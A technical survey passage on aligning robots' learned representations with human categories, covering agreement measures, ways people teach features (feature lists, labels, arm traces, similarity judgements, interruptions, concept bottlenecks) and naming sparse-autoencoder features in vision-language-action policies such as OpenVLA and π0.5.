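A robot can agree 100% with the most common sorting and still disagree with some of the nine people. Its score is easier to interpret when compared with how much the people agree with each other, measured with the same index on the same objects.

The eight cups and boxes show how much difference this can make. Suppose the cup the robot misplaced is square and the box it misplaced is round. Person A sorts the objects into four cups and four boxes, as before. Person B puts the square cup with the boxes, and person C puts the round box with the cups. The adjusted Rand indices are as follows.

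| | Person A | Person B | Person C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person B | 0.49 | | |
| Person C | 0.49 | 0.14 | |
| Robot | 0.125 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

On average, the robot agrees with the three people about as well as they agree with one another (0.37 versus 0.38), although it looked barely better than chance when compared with person A alone. A report should give both averages, along with the range of individual scores.

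A robot can exceed the agreement between people, which researchers often call a ceiling, by finding the most typical sorting. If the robot copied person A's sorting, it would agree with B and C at 0.49 each, while B and C agree with each other at only 0.14. A low ceiling suggests that people don't share a clear category for the robot to match.

Some categories are more widely shared than others, so a single average over all categories would hide differences between them. Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Towards Grounding Concepts for Transfer in Goal Learning from Demonstration*, asked five people to show a robot how to tidy a table, for example by putting markers on a shelf. The robot learned regions of space from where the objects started and ended up. One person's demonstrations were enough for it to learn "left", "right" and "on the shelf" almost as well as from everyone's combined, but they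 gave a poorer estimate of "anywhere on the table".

Chao and colleagues also point out that human categories are graded and hierarchical. Some cups are more typical than others, and the same object can count as "scrambled eggs", "eggs" or "food". Sorting objects into separate groups leaves out this gradation and forces everyone to choose one level. Two people who agree completely about which objects are food and which are eggs may therefore get a low score because one sorted more finely. Asking everyone for the same number of groups reduces the problem, though people may still divide the objects at different levels.

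The choice of people to compare the robot with also matters. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe long-running research into whether people from different cultures, or children and adults, represent the world differently. For a hospital robot, the nurses who will supervise it are a better source of categories than whoever is available in the laboratory.

### When people see only part of the evidence

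A robot may also disagree with people because it can sense something they can't. Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues created this situation with 69 people and a computer agent in *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (2025). Each person and the agent had to sort ten notched circles into three hidden categories. The person saw the circles in grey, with their size and notch angle visible. The agent received numbers for brightness and colour. Neither had enough information to sort the circles accurately alone.

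The two took turns proposing the name A, B or C for a circle, 200 times in all, and the other accepted or rejected each proposal. In one condition, the agent compared how well the proposed name and its current name for the circle explained its own data. It always accepted a name that fitted at least as well, and half the time it accepted one that fitted half as well. In the other conditions, the agent always accepted or always rejected the proposed name.

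The table shows the adjusted Rand index against the hidden categories, before and after.

| Agent's rule | People's groups | Agent's names |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the names | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.06 → 0.61 |
| Always accepts | 0.39 → 0.47 | −0.04 → 0.47 |
| Always rejects | 0.34 → 0.32 | −0.06 → 0.40 |

An agent that ignored the person still reached 0.40, so much of the improvement came from its own data. The difference between comparing names and always accepting them was not statistically significant. The advantage of comparing over always rejecting was significant before correction for all fifteen comparisons in the study, but not after. Evidence for this advantage was stronger on another measure, the overlap between the agent's names and those a statistical model assigned using both sets of observations. The overlap was 0.77 for the agent that compared names and 0.47 for the one that always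 rejected them.

People's own groups never scored above 0.5 on average. If the researchers had used them as the standard, the agent would have scored lower for correctly using colours that people couldn't see. Okumura and colleagues propose using the sorting best supported by both parties' observations as the target. This is easy to check with artificial circles, because the researchers know their true categories, but household objects have no predefined correct categories to check against.

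The exchange of names had less effect on the agent's private categories, which did not differ significantly between the three conditions. *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (Zhang, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) studied two simulated agents that formed emotion categories from images, sounds and simulated bodily signals. Exchanging names also made these agents' names agree more closely, but had much less effect on their underlying representations. An operator and a robot could use the same name for every object in a test and still differ in which objects they treat as nearly alike.

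### Comparing judgements of similarity

To compare representations more directly, researchers ask people to rate how similar pairs of items are. They then calculate how far apart the system's activations are for the same pairs and correlate the two lists. Muttenthaler and colleagues trace the idea to Shepard and Chipman in 1970. The method compares relations among items, so it works even if the person and the machine have entirely different internal quantities. It also allows for degrees of similarity.

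The correlation can be high even when the robot and the person differ in an important way. For example, a person shown a red cup, a blue cup, a red box and a blue box may notice both shape and colour, while the robot represents only shape.

| Pairs | Difference according to the person | Distance in the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Same shape, different colour (2 pairs) | 1 | 0 |
| Same colour, different shape (2 pairs) | 3 | 1 |
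| Different shape and colour (2 pairs) | 4 | 1 |

The correlation over the six pairs is 0.94, although the robot can't tell the red cup from the blue one. Shape accounts for most of the variation in the person's ratings, so ignoring colour lowers the correlation only slightly. As with the rotated box features, even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that any single feature matches a human category.

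A higher agreement score does not always mean better performance. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sucholutsky and Griffiths in which models with high or low similarity to people learned new tasks from a few examples more easily than models with intermediate similarity.

The score also depends on which items the researchers choose. If they tested the robot only on cups that differed only in colour, all its distances would be zero, clearly showing that the robot ignores colour. Someone who needs a robot to fetch the red cup should therefore include pairs that differ only in colour and report the results for those pairs separately.

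## Teaching the robot categories people already have

When a robot can't tell a red cup from a blue one, or groups drinks with shampoo, its developers can change what it learns instead of looking for names for what it has already learned. This takes some input from people, who in the studies below ticked items on a list, said a few words while sorting objects, dragged a robot arm away from a laptop, or just browsed sounds and videos.

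### What the teaching should achieve

Bobu, Peng and colleagues state the aim as an optimisation problem. In a situation $s$, the person observes $o_H$ and the robot observes $o_R$, and their representations $\phi_H$ and $\phi_R$ turn these observations into lists of numbers. The alignment between the two representations is

$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H)=-\min_F\sum_{s}\left\|F^{T}\phi_R(o_R)-\phi_H(o_H)\right\|^2-\lambda\,\dim(\Phi_R)$$

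Here $F$ is a matrix that translates the robot's features into the person's by scaling them and adding them together. The sum measures the error that remains after the best such translation. The last term subtracts $\lambda$ for every number in the robot's representation, which discourages features that have nothing to do with the task. A well-aligned representation therefore contains what the person cares about and little else, in a form that is easy to translate. Bobu, Peng and colleagues also want people to be able to understand the representation, and they expect this to follow almost automatically if it is easy to translate.

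In the example of boxes that differ in size and weight, a robot with the two rotated features can recover both properties exactly, so its alignment is $-2\lambda$, the same as for a robot with one feature for size and one for weight. A robot that records only size has one less $\lambda$ subtracted but loses about 1 for every box, because it can't recover the weight. So the definition requires the right information in a simple form, but it doesn't require any single feature to match a word. Developers who want features that match words need to require more than alignment in this sense.

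Nobody can write down $\phi_H$ directly, so researchers need ways to get information about it with little human effort. After reviewing more than 100 papers, Bobu, Peng and colleagues conclude that more structured representations are better aligned but always require more effort from people.

### Choosing from a list

In the simplest kind of input, a person chooses which of the robot's existing quantities matter. Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz (2018), in *Human-Driven Feature Selection for a Robotic Agent Learning Classification Tasks from Demonstration*, tried this with a robot sorting groceries into produce, snacks, cans and jars, and beverages. The robot could compute 84 quantities for each object. Some were properties of the object, such as its colour, weight and size, while others described the angles of the robot's arm joints or the noise in the room.

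Ten participants ticked the quantities they thought would help the robot tell the four groups apart. Another ten crossed out quantities they thought it should ignore. A third set of ten chose three example objects per group, and software used these to work out which quantities mattered. The researchers then trained classifiers and tested them on 1,000 images.

With only 12 training images, classifiers that used the ticked quantities made significantly fewer errors than those that used all 84. They also beat classifiers whose quantities software had selected from the training data, which were no better than those without any selection. When there are 84 quantities and 12 objects, something irrelevant like an elbow angle can separate the groups by accident, and a person knows to disregard it. With 100 training images, software could select quantities about as well as people could. (The significance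 tests counted ten classifiers trained with one person's list as ten separate observations, so they overstate how much ten people can prove.)

Bullard and colleagues had expected people to do better by choosing examples than by ticking a list. They suspected that ticking worked because everyone understands the colour and weight of groceries, so they surveyed 48 people online about three other tasks. People mostly chose quantities that earlier research had found useful for the game Pac-Man and for a robot moving through a crowd, but not for a firefighting robot that had to distinguish fire, smoke and thermal reflections. The useful quantities for that task included the skewness of pixel intensities in a thermal image. A list of unnamed directions in a neural network would presumably be harder still to choose from, so this method works only once the robot has quantities that people can understand.

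### Tying an axis to a set of words

A second approach uses labels while the robot is still learning its features. Hristov, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2018), in *Interpretable Latent Spaces for Learning from Demonstration*, trained a network to compress each image $\mathbf x$ into four numbers $\mathbf z$ and to reconstruct the image from them. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\beta\,D_{KL}\big(q(\mathbf z|\mathbf x)\,\|\,p(\mathbf z)\big)-\alpha\,\mathbb E_{q(\mathbf z|\mathbf x)}\big[\log p(\mathbf x|\mathbf z)\big]+\gamma\sum_i H(z_i\mathbf w_i^{T},\mathbf y_i)$$

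The first term keeps the distribution of $\mathbf z$ close to independent standard normals, and the second rewards accurate reconstruction. Together they are a common method for learning without labels. The third term adds a simple classifier with weights $\mathbf w_i$ for each group of words, such as colours, and $H$ penalises it for predicting the wrong label $\mathbf y_i$. Each classifier takes only one of the four numbers as input. If the colour classifier uses the first number and the object-type classifier uses the second, a rotation that mixed the two would give both classifiers a blend and raise their errors, so the labels remove the freedom to rotate.

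One demonstration supplied all the labels for the test with real objects. A person wearing an eye tracker sorted juggling balls and orbs by type and colour while describing each step aloud. Software cut out a small picture around each point the person looked at and attached the words for that step. It also collected pictures of objects that the person never mentioned, such as Lego bricks, which the robot was supposed to classify as unknown. The researchers then shifted the pictures and added noise, producing 7,500 images of 15 objects.

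They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of objects given a label that really belong to it) and recall (the share of objects belonging to a label that receive it). A perfect score is 1. The table shows the average score over the labels in each group, including "unknown".

| Categories | Labels and reconstruction | Labels only | Reconstruction only |
|---|---|---|---|
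| Colours of simulated shapes | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Types of simulated shapes | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Colours of real objects | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Types of real objects | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.22 |

The labels clearly help. Reconstruction also helps in three of the four rows, mostly because it makes unknown objects easier to recognise, but it hurts when the robot has to tell hearts from squares. The last column exaggerates the advantage of labels, because Hristov and colleagues assigned the four numbers in that version in a fixed order without checking which came closest to colour or type. The test images were a fifth of the altered pictures, so they probably showed mostly the same physical objects as the training images.

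### Tracing a feature with the robot's arm

Labels suit categories such as "red", but many things people care about are matters of degree, such as how close a cup of coffee is to a laptop. People are bad at putting exact numbers on these, but they can move the robot's arm from a position where the quantity is high to one where it is low. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced recordings of these movements, called *feature traces*.

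Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, describe the procedure for the laptop. The person places the robot's hand directly above the laptop, starts recording, and moves the hand sideways until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights. The robot then trains a small neural network $\phi$ to give higher values to earlier positions in each trace. For two positions $s$ and $s'$, the network's probability that the first has the higher value is

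$$P(s\succ s')=\frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}}$$

and training minimises

$$L=-\sum_{\text{ordered pairs}}\log P(s\succ s')-\mu\sum_{\text{equal pairs}}\big[\log P(s\succ s')+\log P(s'\succ s)\big]$$

Each ordered pair comes from a single trace. Each equal pair matches the start of one trace with the start of another, or the end of one with the end of another. The loss term for equal pairs is lowest when both probabilities are one half, so it pushes all starts towards one value and all ends towards another. The constant $\mu$ sets the weight of this term.

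A short movement yields a lot of data. A trace in these experiments had 31 positions on average, which makes 465 ordered pairs. Ten such traces give 4,650 ordered pairs and 90 equal pairs.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues compared the learned features with the formulas the teachers had in mind, at 10,000 positions throughout the arm's reach. When an expert moved a real arm, four traces were enough to teach the network the distance to the laptop or the height above the table. More complicated features needed more traces. The network learned only the general shape of the hardest one, which penalised being above either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them.

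The robot also had help beyond the traces. It received the positions of all objects instead of having to find them in camera images. Training on positions and orientations together worked badly, because the two vary together by chance in a small set of traces. The researchers therefore gave each network only positions or only orientations, which meant choosing in advance what kind of feature it should learn.

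Twelve people new to the method taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each feature. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to those of an untrained network. All twelve had a technical background, and several complained about dragging a three-dimensional arm with a mouse.

### How a taught feature changes what the robot does

A trace teaches the robot what "near the laptop" means but not whether the person wants the cup to be there. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore classes traces as a supplement that needs another kind of feedback. A small example shows how the two work together, using the laptop feature from the study by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues:

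$$\phi_{\text{laptop}}=\max(0.3-d,\;0)$$

where $d$ is the horizontal distance to the laptop in metres. The feature is 0.3 directly above the laptop and 0 from 30 centimetres outwards.

Suppose the robot already has a feature for height above the table, with a weight of 10. The robot multiplies each feature by its weight at every moment of a path, adds up the results, and chooses the path with the lowest total. The direct path takes five moments, at distances of 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4 metres from the laptop, so the laptop feature adds up to 0.5. The detour takes seven moments and stays at least 0.3 metres away. The hand is 0.1 metres above the table on both paths.

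The laptop feature is new, so its weight is 0 and the robot plans the direct path. The person pushes the arm onto the detour. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues update a weight $w$ by comparing the feature's total $\Phi$ on the two paths:

$$w'=w-\eta\,\big(\Phi_{\text{corrected}}-\Phi_{\text{planned}}\big)$$

The update changes only the weight of the feature that differs most between the paths, here the laptop feature. With a step size $\eta$ of 10, its weight becomes $0-10\times(0-0.5)=5$.

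| Path | Height total | Laptop total | Cost before the push | Cost after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Around the laptop | 0.7 | 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

One push is now enough to make the robot go around the laptop. Without the laptop feature, the robot would have had to explain the push by height alone. It would have lowered the weight for height from 10 to 8, giving the two paths penalties of 4.0 and 5.6. It would still have carried the coffee over the laptop, and it would have wrongly concluded that the person cares less about height.

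The experiments compared teaching the robot features with training a neural network to learn the person's preferences directly from demonstrations of the whole task. When the robot lacked one feature, teaching it that feature gave better results than the network, even when novices taught the feature with a mouse and an expert gave the demonstrations on the real arm. When the robot began with no features, the result depended on the teacher. According to Bobu, Peng and colleagues, features taught by experts cut the error to about a third of the network's, while noisy features gave about the same error as the network. Novices might do better with a real arm, but nobody has shown this, since the study had to be run online because of the pandemic.

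### Similarity judgements and browsing

Teaching features one at a time is slow if there are many of them, and some have no obvious highest and lowest point. In 2023, Bobu, Liu and colleagues proposed asking which robot movements are alike. From three movements, the person picks the two that are most similar, and training pulls these two together and pushes the third away. The usual loss for this is

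$$L(A,P,N)=\max\big(d(A,P)-d(A,N)+m,\;0\big)$$

where $A$ and $P$ are the similar pair, $N$ is the odd one out, and $d$ is the squared distance between their features. The loss is zero once $N$ is further from $A$ than $P$ is, by at least the margin $m$.

Bobu, Peng and colleagues report that representations learned from such human input were usually better aligned than ones learned without it, though not when people gave too few answers. The judgements don't produce named features, however, because the loss depends only on distances, which stay the same when the representation is rotated. Someone who wants a feature for "close to the laptop" still has to find the matching direction in the representation afterwards.

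Answering such questions is also tedious. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) instead used the options people try out anyway when they customise a robot. Twenty-five people designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that was to help them find things in a room. They needed one signal each for waiting, searching, having found an item and needing help to fetch it. They could search 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements, and the interface displayed up to 100 options at a time. Dennler and colleagues counted the options that people tried out on the robot as *explored* and the rest as *ignored*. They then applied the loss above to sets of three options, two from one group and one from the other.

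On average, each person browsed for about 11 minutes and explored 73 options, or one every 9 seconds. When people chose their favourite of three options, each choice took 27 seconds. Browsing also produces many more comparisons. If someone tries 10 of 100 sounds, browsing produces 44,100 possible sets of three. But 40,050 of these are weak evidence, because the pair treated as similar consists of two ignored sounds, and the person may have rejected one as too harsh and the other as too sad, or scrolled past both without thinking.

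A second group of 42 people ranked signals, and the researchers tested how quickly a simple model could learn each person's taste from the features. They tried five sizes of representation for each of the three kinds of signal, and a method trained on browsing data came first in 13 of the 15 tests. Three of the seven methods used browsing data, so they would be expected to win about six tests by chance. For sounds described by eight features, the best method with browsing data scored 0.438 and the best without it scored 0.267, on a scale where 1 means the model found the person's taste immediately.

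People see head gestures of fear and excitement as entirely different, but the joint angles are very similar, so a network that learns to reconstruct movements puts them close together. Human input can add this distinction. However, the results for head movements were less clear than this example suggests. In a test of how well a larger model could predict people's rankings, features from an untrained random network did as well as the best of the other features.

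### Learning from interruptions

People also reveal what they care about when they stop a robot. In *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* by Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2025), a person interrupts a robot during a household task, and the robot infers a feature that explains the mistake and adjusts its policy. In a study with 48 participants, the robot performed better than a version without such features. Participants also found it easier to use and less work, and they trusted it more.

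An earlier plan for the project, *Towards Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* by Hedlund-Botti, Moorman and colleagues (2024), describes how the inference could work. In a pilot, 13 participants watched a Spot robot load a dishwasher, put bleach away, sweep up imitation glass and cut play-dough cookies, and explained why they interrupted it. Their reasons, which supply the names for the features, were an object's orientation, its position relative to other objects, and the robot's speed. A network would then learn to predict the reason from how the robot and objects moved and when the person interrupted. For instance, if someone stops the robot while it is pointing a knife at them, the robot might ask whether it should change the knife's orientation.

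The design assumes that two people who interrupt in the same situation do so for the same reason. In the pilot, many participants interrupted too late, after the robot had made a mistake it couldn't fix, such as sweeping all the glass onto the floor. The researchers planned to add a warning button that people could press earlier without stopping the robot.

People may like any robot that offers a reason, so a comparison with a robot that has no features can't show that naming the right feature matters. To test this, the 2024 plan included a condition in which the robot deliberately states and uses a feature other than the one it inferred.

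### Categories written in words

Newer methods get the categories from language models, so people don't have to label or trace anything. Many use a *concept bottleneck*, in which the model first predicts concepts that people understand and then predicts its answer from those concepts (*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, 2026). If a concept is wrong, a person can correct it and see whether the answer changes.

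*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this to robots that heat bread, make coffee or put away groceries. A large language model first turns a description of the task into a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a door is open or an object is inside a container. A vision-language model then labels each training image with the concepts that hold, and a single layer on top of a fixed image encoder learns to predict these labels as values between 0 and 1. Finally, a decision tree, which tests one concept at a time, learns to predict which skill an expert would choose. The tree can also use the concepts from the previous step, which helps when the right skill for an image depends on what has already happened.

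People still have to describe the task, define the available skills and record which one is right at each step. When the robot runs, it no longer needs the vision-language model, and anyone can follow the path through the tree. If the robot tries to take bread out of a closed oven because it has misclassified the door as open, a person can correct that one value and the tree will select a skill again, without retraining. Only the choice of skill is transparent, because a separate policy turns the skill into movement.

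ConceptTree completed more tasks overall than the four methods it was compared with, especially when the tasks were complex. Three of those methods also used concepts, and the fourth was a vision-language model that chose skills directly from the images and a task description. The comparison therefore supports using a tree over simpler ways of using concepts, but it doesn't measure how much better or worse the robot would do if the same image encoder could ignore the concepts.

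The concepts also depend on how the vision-language model applies the words. If it labels a slightly open door "closed", the robot will learn that meaning, and an operator who would call that door open won't discover the difference from the tree.

A subtler problem is that a concept's value can carry more information than the concept itself. Wen and colleagues train the concept layer partly on how well a simple classifier can predict the expert's skill from it. This training favors exact values that encode useful details beyond a plain yes or no. A tree that tested "door open" once at 0.2 and again at 0.9 would be using a distinction that the words don't express. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examined this problem in models that identify birds from concepts such as "has red wing". Some models use information that bypasses the concepts, and others encode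 extra information in the concepts' scores. The concepts alone could account for an accuracy of only about 37%. The study used photographs of birds, but the same shortcuts are possible with a robot's camera images.

### Where teaching fails

People can teach a robot only the categories they think of. Bobu, Peng and colleagues consider it impossible to list in advance everything a person may care about. Interruptions help because a mistake reminds people of something they forgot to mention, but only if the mistake happens and they react in time. The feature-trace study didn't test whether people can come up with features, because the researchers told participants what to teach. Some features are also hard to teach with this method even when people know they matter. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues give the example of comfort, which is so abstract that a person might not know how to trace it.

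Robots can sometimes detect that a feature is missing, but Bobu and Peng describe cases where this is difficult. The robot may mistake a missing feature for a clumsy correction by an inexperienced user. It can also miss the gap because its existing features happen to explain the correction, as height did in the laptop example. This is more likely when the robot has many features, since there are more ways to explain any one push.

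A feature can also be present but wrong in places the teaching didn't cover. Suppose all the traces for the laptop ran to its right. The network has no examples on the left and might give a value of 0.1 there where the correct one is 0. If a box later blocks the right side, the robot must choose between the direct path and a detour on the left. Five wrong values of 0.1, at a weight of 5, raise the cost of the detour from 7.0 to 9.5. The direct path costs 7.5, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop again. Every trace the person gave was correct, and the feature is still correct to the right of the laptop. More traces would fix this, but Bobu and Peng note that the robot must first recognise that the feature is poorly learned, not missing. Otherwise it may ask the person to teach a new feature when it needs more examples of the old one.

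Finally, human categories may leave out information the robot could use. Thrun's robot located itself better with features it had learned than with doors or ceiling lights, and Bullard's participants overlooked the statistics that help distinguish smoke from fire. The loss is probably small where people know the task well and training data are scarce, as with the 12 images of groceries, and larger where the robot has plenty of data or senses things people can't.

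Developers can avoid some of this loss by teaching only part of the representation. Hristov and colleagues attached words to two of their network's four numbers and left the other two free to hold details the words leave out, such as an object's position in the picture. But a policy that can use the free numbers can make decisions without the named ones, so an operator who watches only the named ones may miss the reason for a movement.

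## Extracting features from a trained robot policy and naming them

A developer who downloads a finished policy cannot teach it categories first, so any names have to come from its activations. Most of the studies below use two policies, OpenVLA and π0.5. OpenVLA has seven billion parameters and uses a single language model both to interpret the scene and to generate the movement. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has a vision-language backbone that processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network called the *action expert* that generates the movement.

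To find features in a trained robot policy, researchers run it on many episodes, record one layer's outputs, and train a sparse autoencoder on the recordings. They then look for a category that fits each feature.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A policy splits its input into *tokens*. A token may be a patch of a camera image, a piece of the instruction or a part of the coming movement, and a layer produces one vector for each. Let $x$ be one of these vectors, with $d$ numbers. Ahmed and colleagues use an autoencoder that first calculates the strength $\alpha_i$ of each of $m$ features:

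$$\alpha_i=\gamma_i\,\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+b_i)$$

Negative results become zero, so a feature can be completely off. The autoencoder then rebuilds $x$ by adding the features' directions $u_i$, each multiplied by its strength, to a constant vector $v$:

$$\hat x=v+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i u_i$$

Every direction has length 1. Training chooses the directions along with the scales $\gamma_i$, the weights $w_i$ and the constants $b_i$ and $v$. The training objective is to minimise

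$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer of them active.

Suppose a vector has two coordinates and the autoencoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the vector (3, 4) exactly from the first two directions at strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone at strength 5. The penalty is $7\lambda$ in the first case and $5\lambda$ in the second, so training favours the single feature. In the box example, nothing in the data favoured size and weight over a rotated pair of features. A preference for few active features can break such ties, but it may do so wrongly. If two separate things were present at strengths 3 and 4, the autoencoder would still use the third feature.

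Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features, setting the rest to zero. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) keep 100 features per vector, and Jin and colleagues keep 64 on average. Ahmed and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that about 50 of the 16,384 features they extracted from OpenVLA were on at a time.

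### Layer, size and tokens

Researchers have chosen the layer in different ways. Swann and colleagues recorded four layers in each part of π0.5 and found the clearest features in layers 5 and 11 of the backbone, while the first layer mostly mirrored the input. Ahmed and colleagues used layer 20 of OpenVLA's 32, reasoning that middle layers represent the scene well. For a third policy, LingBot-VLA, they tried three layers and reported the one that gave the most names, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. Jin and colleagues picked OpenVLA's last layer because the autoencoder disrupted the robot's behaviour least there.

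Superposition is a reason to make the autoencoder larger than the layer, and Ahmed and colleagues used four features per coordinate. But a larger autoencoder doesn't always yield more active features. Jin and colleagues gave theirs 32,768 features for OpenVLA's 4,096 coordinates, but at layer 16 only about 1,000 of them (3.1%) ever switched on, far fewer than the number of coordinates. Swann and colleagues also found that larger autoencoders had more dead features, so they used one feature per coordinate for π0.5. They suspect that robotics datasets are too small to support more.

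The most disputed choice is whether to keep the tokens separate. At each time step, π0.5's backbone handles 768 image tokens as well as the instruction. Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens into one vector, mainly because a robot's behaviour unfolds in time steps, each with one observation and one action, while a single image patch means little by itself. They also wanted to save storage, since one layer's separate tokens would have taken about 3.5 terabytes for 2,000 episodes, whereas the averages take under 5 gigabytes.

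Averaging over tokens can hide a large change in one of them. If one token among 768 changes by 7.68 along some direction, the average changes by only 0.01. Averaging also removes the information about which tokens a feature was active on. Ahmed and colleagues fit one autoencoder to individual tokens instead, so they can distinguish a feature that is active on a patch showing the bowl from one that is active where the policy outputs the next gripper command.

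### Why a low reconstruction error is not enough

Researchers usually check an autoencoder by measuring how much of the activations' variance it reproduces. Jin and colleagues also checked the robot's behaviour. While the robot was running, they replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and counted how many tasks the robot still completed.

| Policy and layer | Variance explained | Success, unmodified | Success with the reconstruction |
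|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

At layer 16, the autoencoder reproduced 99.9% of the variance, but the robot completed no tasks. Variance measures how much a quantity changes, which may have little to do with how much the policy depends on it. Suppose directions that describe the scene account for 99% of the variance, and one direction that controls when the gripper closes accounts for 1%. An autoencoder that drops the gripper direction still reproduces 99% of the variance, but the gripper won't close at the right time.

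Jin and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's collapse to how it encodes movements. It represents each movement as seven numbers, each with 256 possible values, so a small error in an early layer can make it pick the wrong value. Failed attempts usually ended with the arm almost still. The camera image then stopped changing, so nothing prompted the policy to move again. π0.5 outputs continuous values and tolerates small errors better. A result from Grant and colleagues supports this explanation. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant that also outputs continuous values, still succeeded 80% of the time when they wrote back reconstructions of its separate tokens.

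Their study also tested training autoencoders on averaged tokens. Unmodified, π0.5 completed 89.9% of tasks across LIBERO's four groups, or *suites*. It completed 3.3% when the reconstruction came from an autoencoder trained on averages of the 50 tokens for the coming movement, although that autoencoder explained over 95% of the variance. The effect of averaging varied widely across the five policies compared.

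| Policy | Success, tokens separate | Success, tokens averaged |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| SmolVLA | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |

These figures come from overwriting the activation completely. Grant and colleagues also tried a gentler method, residual write-back, which keeps the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to capture. With this method, the collapse disappeared in OpenVLA-OFT, and averaging did no harm in GR00T N1.5 or X-VLA either. So the low numbers show that an average lacks details some policies need to act. The features found in an average may still be meaningful, since "the arm is carrying something" could be readable from an average that is useless for steering the arm.

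Conversely, features can be named well even if the policy couldn't run on them. Ahmed and colleagues worked at layer 20 of OpenVLA, between two layers where Jin and colleagues' reconstructions stopped the robot. Ahmed and colleagues only read the features to monitor the robot, so the policy runs as before. But on one suite their features left 19.5% of the variance unexplained, and that part could include a quantity the policy relies on. Jin and colleagues saw such a loss when they trained simple classifiers to predict whether an OpenVLA episode would succeed from its average activation. On the Spatial suite, balanced accuracy was 98% with the original activations and 79% with the autoencoder's features, compared with 50% for guessing.

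### Naming by watching

The most direct way to name a feature is to look at what the robot is doing when the feature is active. Swann and colleagues start from a random episode and display its 50 to 100 most active features as rows of a chart, aligned with the camera frames. They then search all recordings for the ten episodes in which a feature reaches its highest values and check whether the same kind of event recurs.

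One feature in π0.5 activated when the gripper grasped an object and when it put the object down, so it activated twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. Another was active when the gripper was above an object, about to grasp it. In recordings of real robots, a third feature activated 16 times while the arm moved eight bottles, each time as a bottle or the target plate came into view.

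To estimate how many features have a recognisable meaning, the researchers drew 20 at random from each of six layers across OpenVLA and two versions of π0.5. They judged 95 of the 120 (79%) interpretable. They counted a feature as interpretable if its activity consistently lined up with an event or visual state that a person could identify, but they set no limit on how often the two could fail to match.

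Naming a feature from its strongest examples can also mislead. If a feature responds strongly to ten grasps and weakly to 500 frames of other things, someone who sees only the strongest responses will name it "grasp". Swann and colleagues did look at held-out episodes before classing a feature as general, so Ahmed and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they object that names chosen this way are never tested on other episodes. But Swann and colleagues checked these episodes by eye and left out features whose meaning was ambiguous.

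### Ranking against events in the arm's motion

Jin and colleagues wanted to avoid watching thousands of features, so they began with the arm's movement. Their software reduces the gripper's path to the fewest points that, when joined by straight lines, stay close to the real path. The points tend to fall where the movement changes, and an episode has about four to seven. The software groups similar points from different episodes of a task, using the camera images, the robot's state and the progress of the episode. It keeps the groups that occur in at least half of the episodes.

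Each feature then gets a score for how well its activity matches the timing of these events. Let $z_t$ be the feature's strength at time $t$ and $t_i$ the time of an event. The score is

$$s_i=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{\delta=-5}^{5}\tilde q(\delta)\,z_{t_i+\delta}\Big)$$

where $\tilde q$ is one of three templates: a brief pulse, a step up or a step down. The software shifts each template to have mean 0 and scales it to length 1. A feature that is off for the five steps before the event and at strength 1 from then on scores 1.65 on the step-up template and 0.26 on the pulse. A feature that stays at strength 5 throughout scores 0 on all three.

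This ranking finds features that a search for high activity would miss. In OpenVLA, only 5% of the top event features were also among the features with the highest average activity. But the ranking depends on the arm's motion, so it can't detect an object slipping from the gripper if the arm stays on the same path.

The method also does not name features. A vision-language model writes a short phrase for each group of events, such as an approach or a release, but Jin and colleagues say that the meaning of individual features is still unclear. A feature that rises abruptly when the gripper closes might represent the grasp, the end of the approach or the sight of the bowl filling the wrist camera's image.

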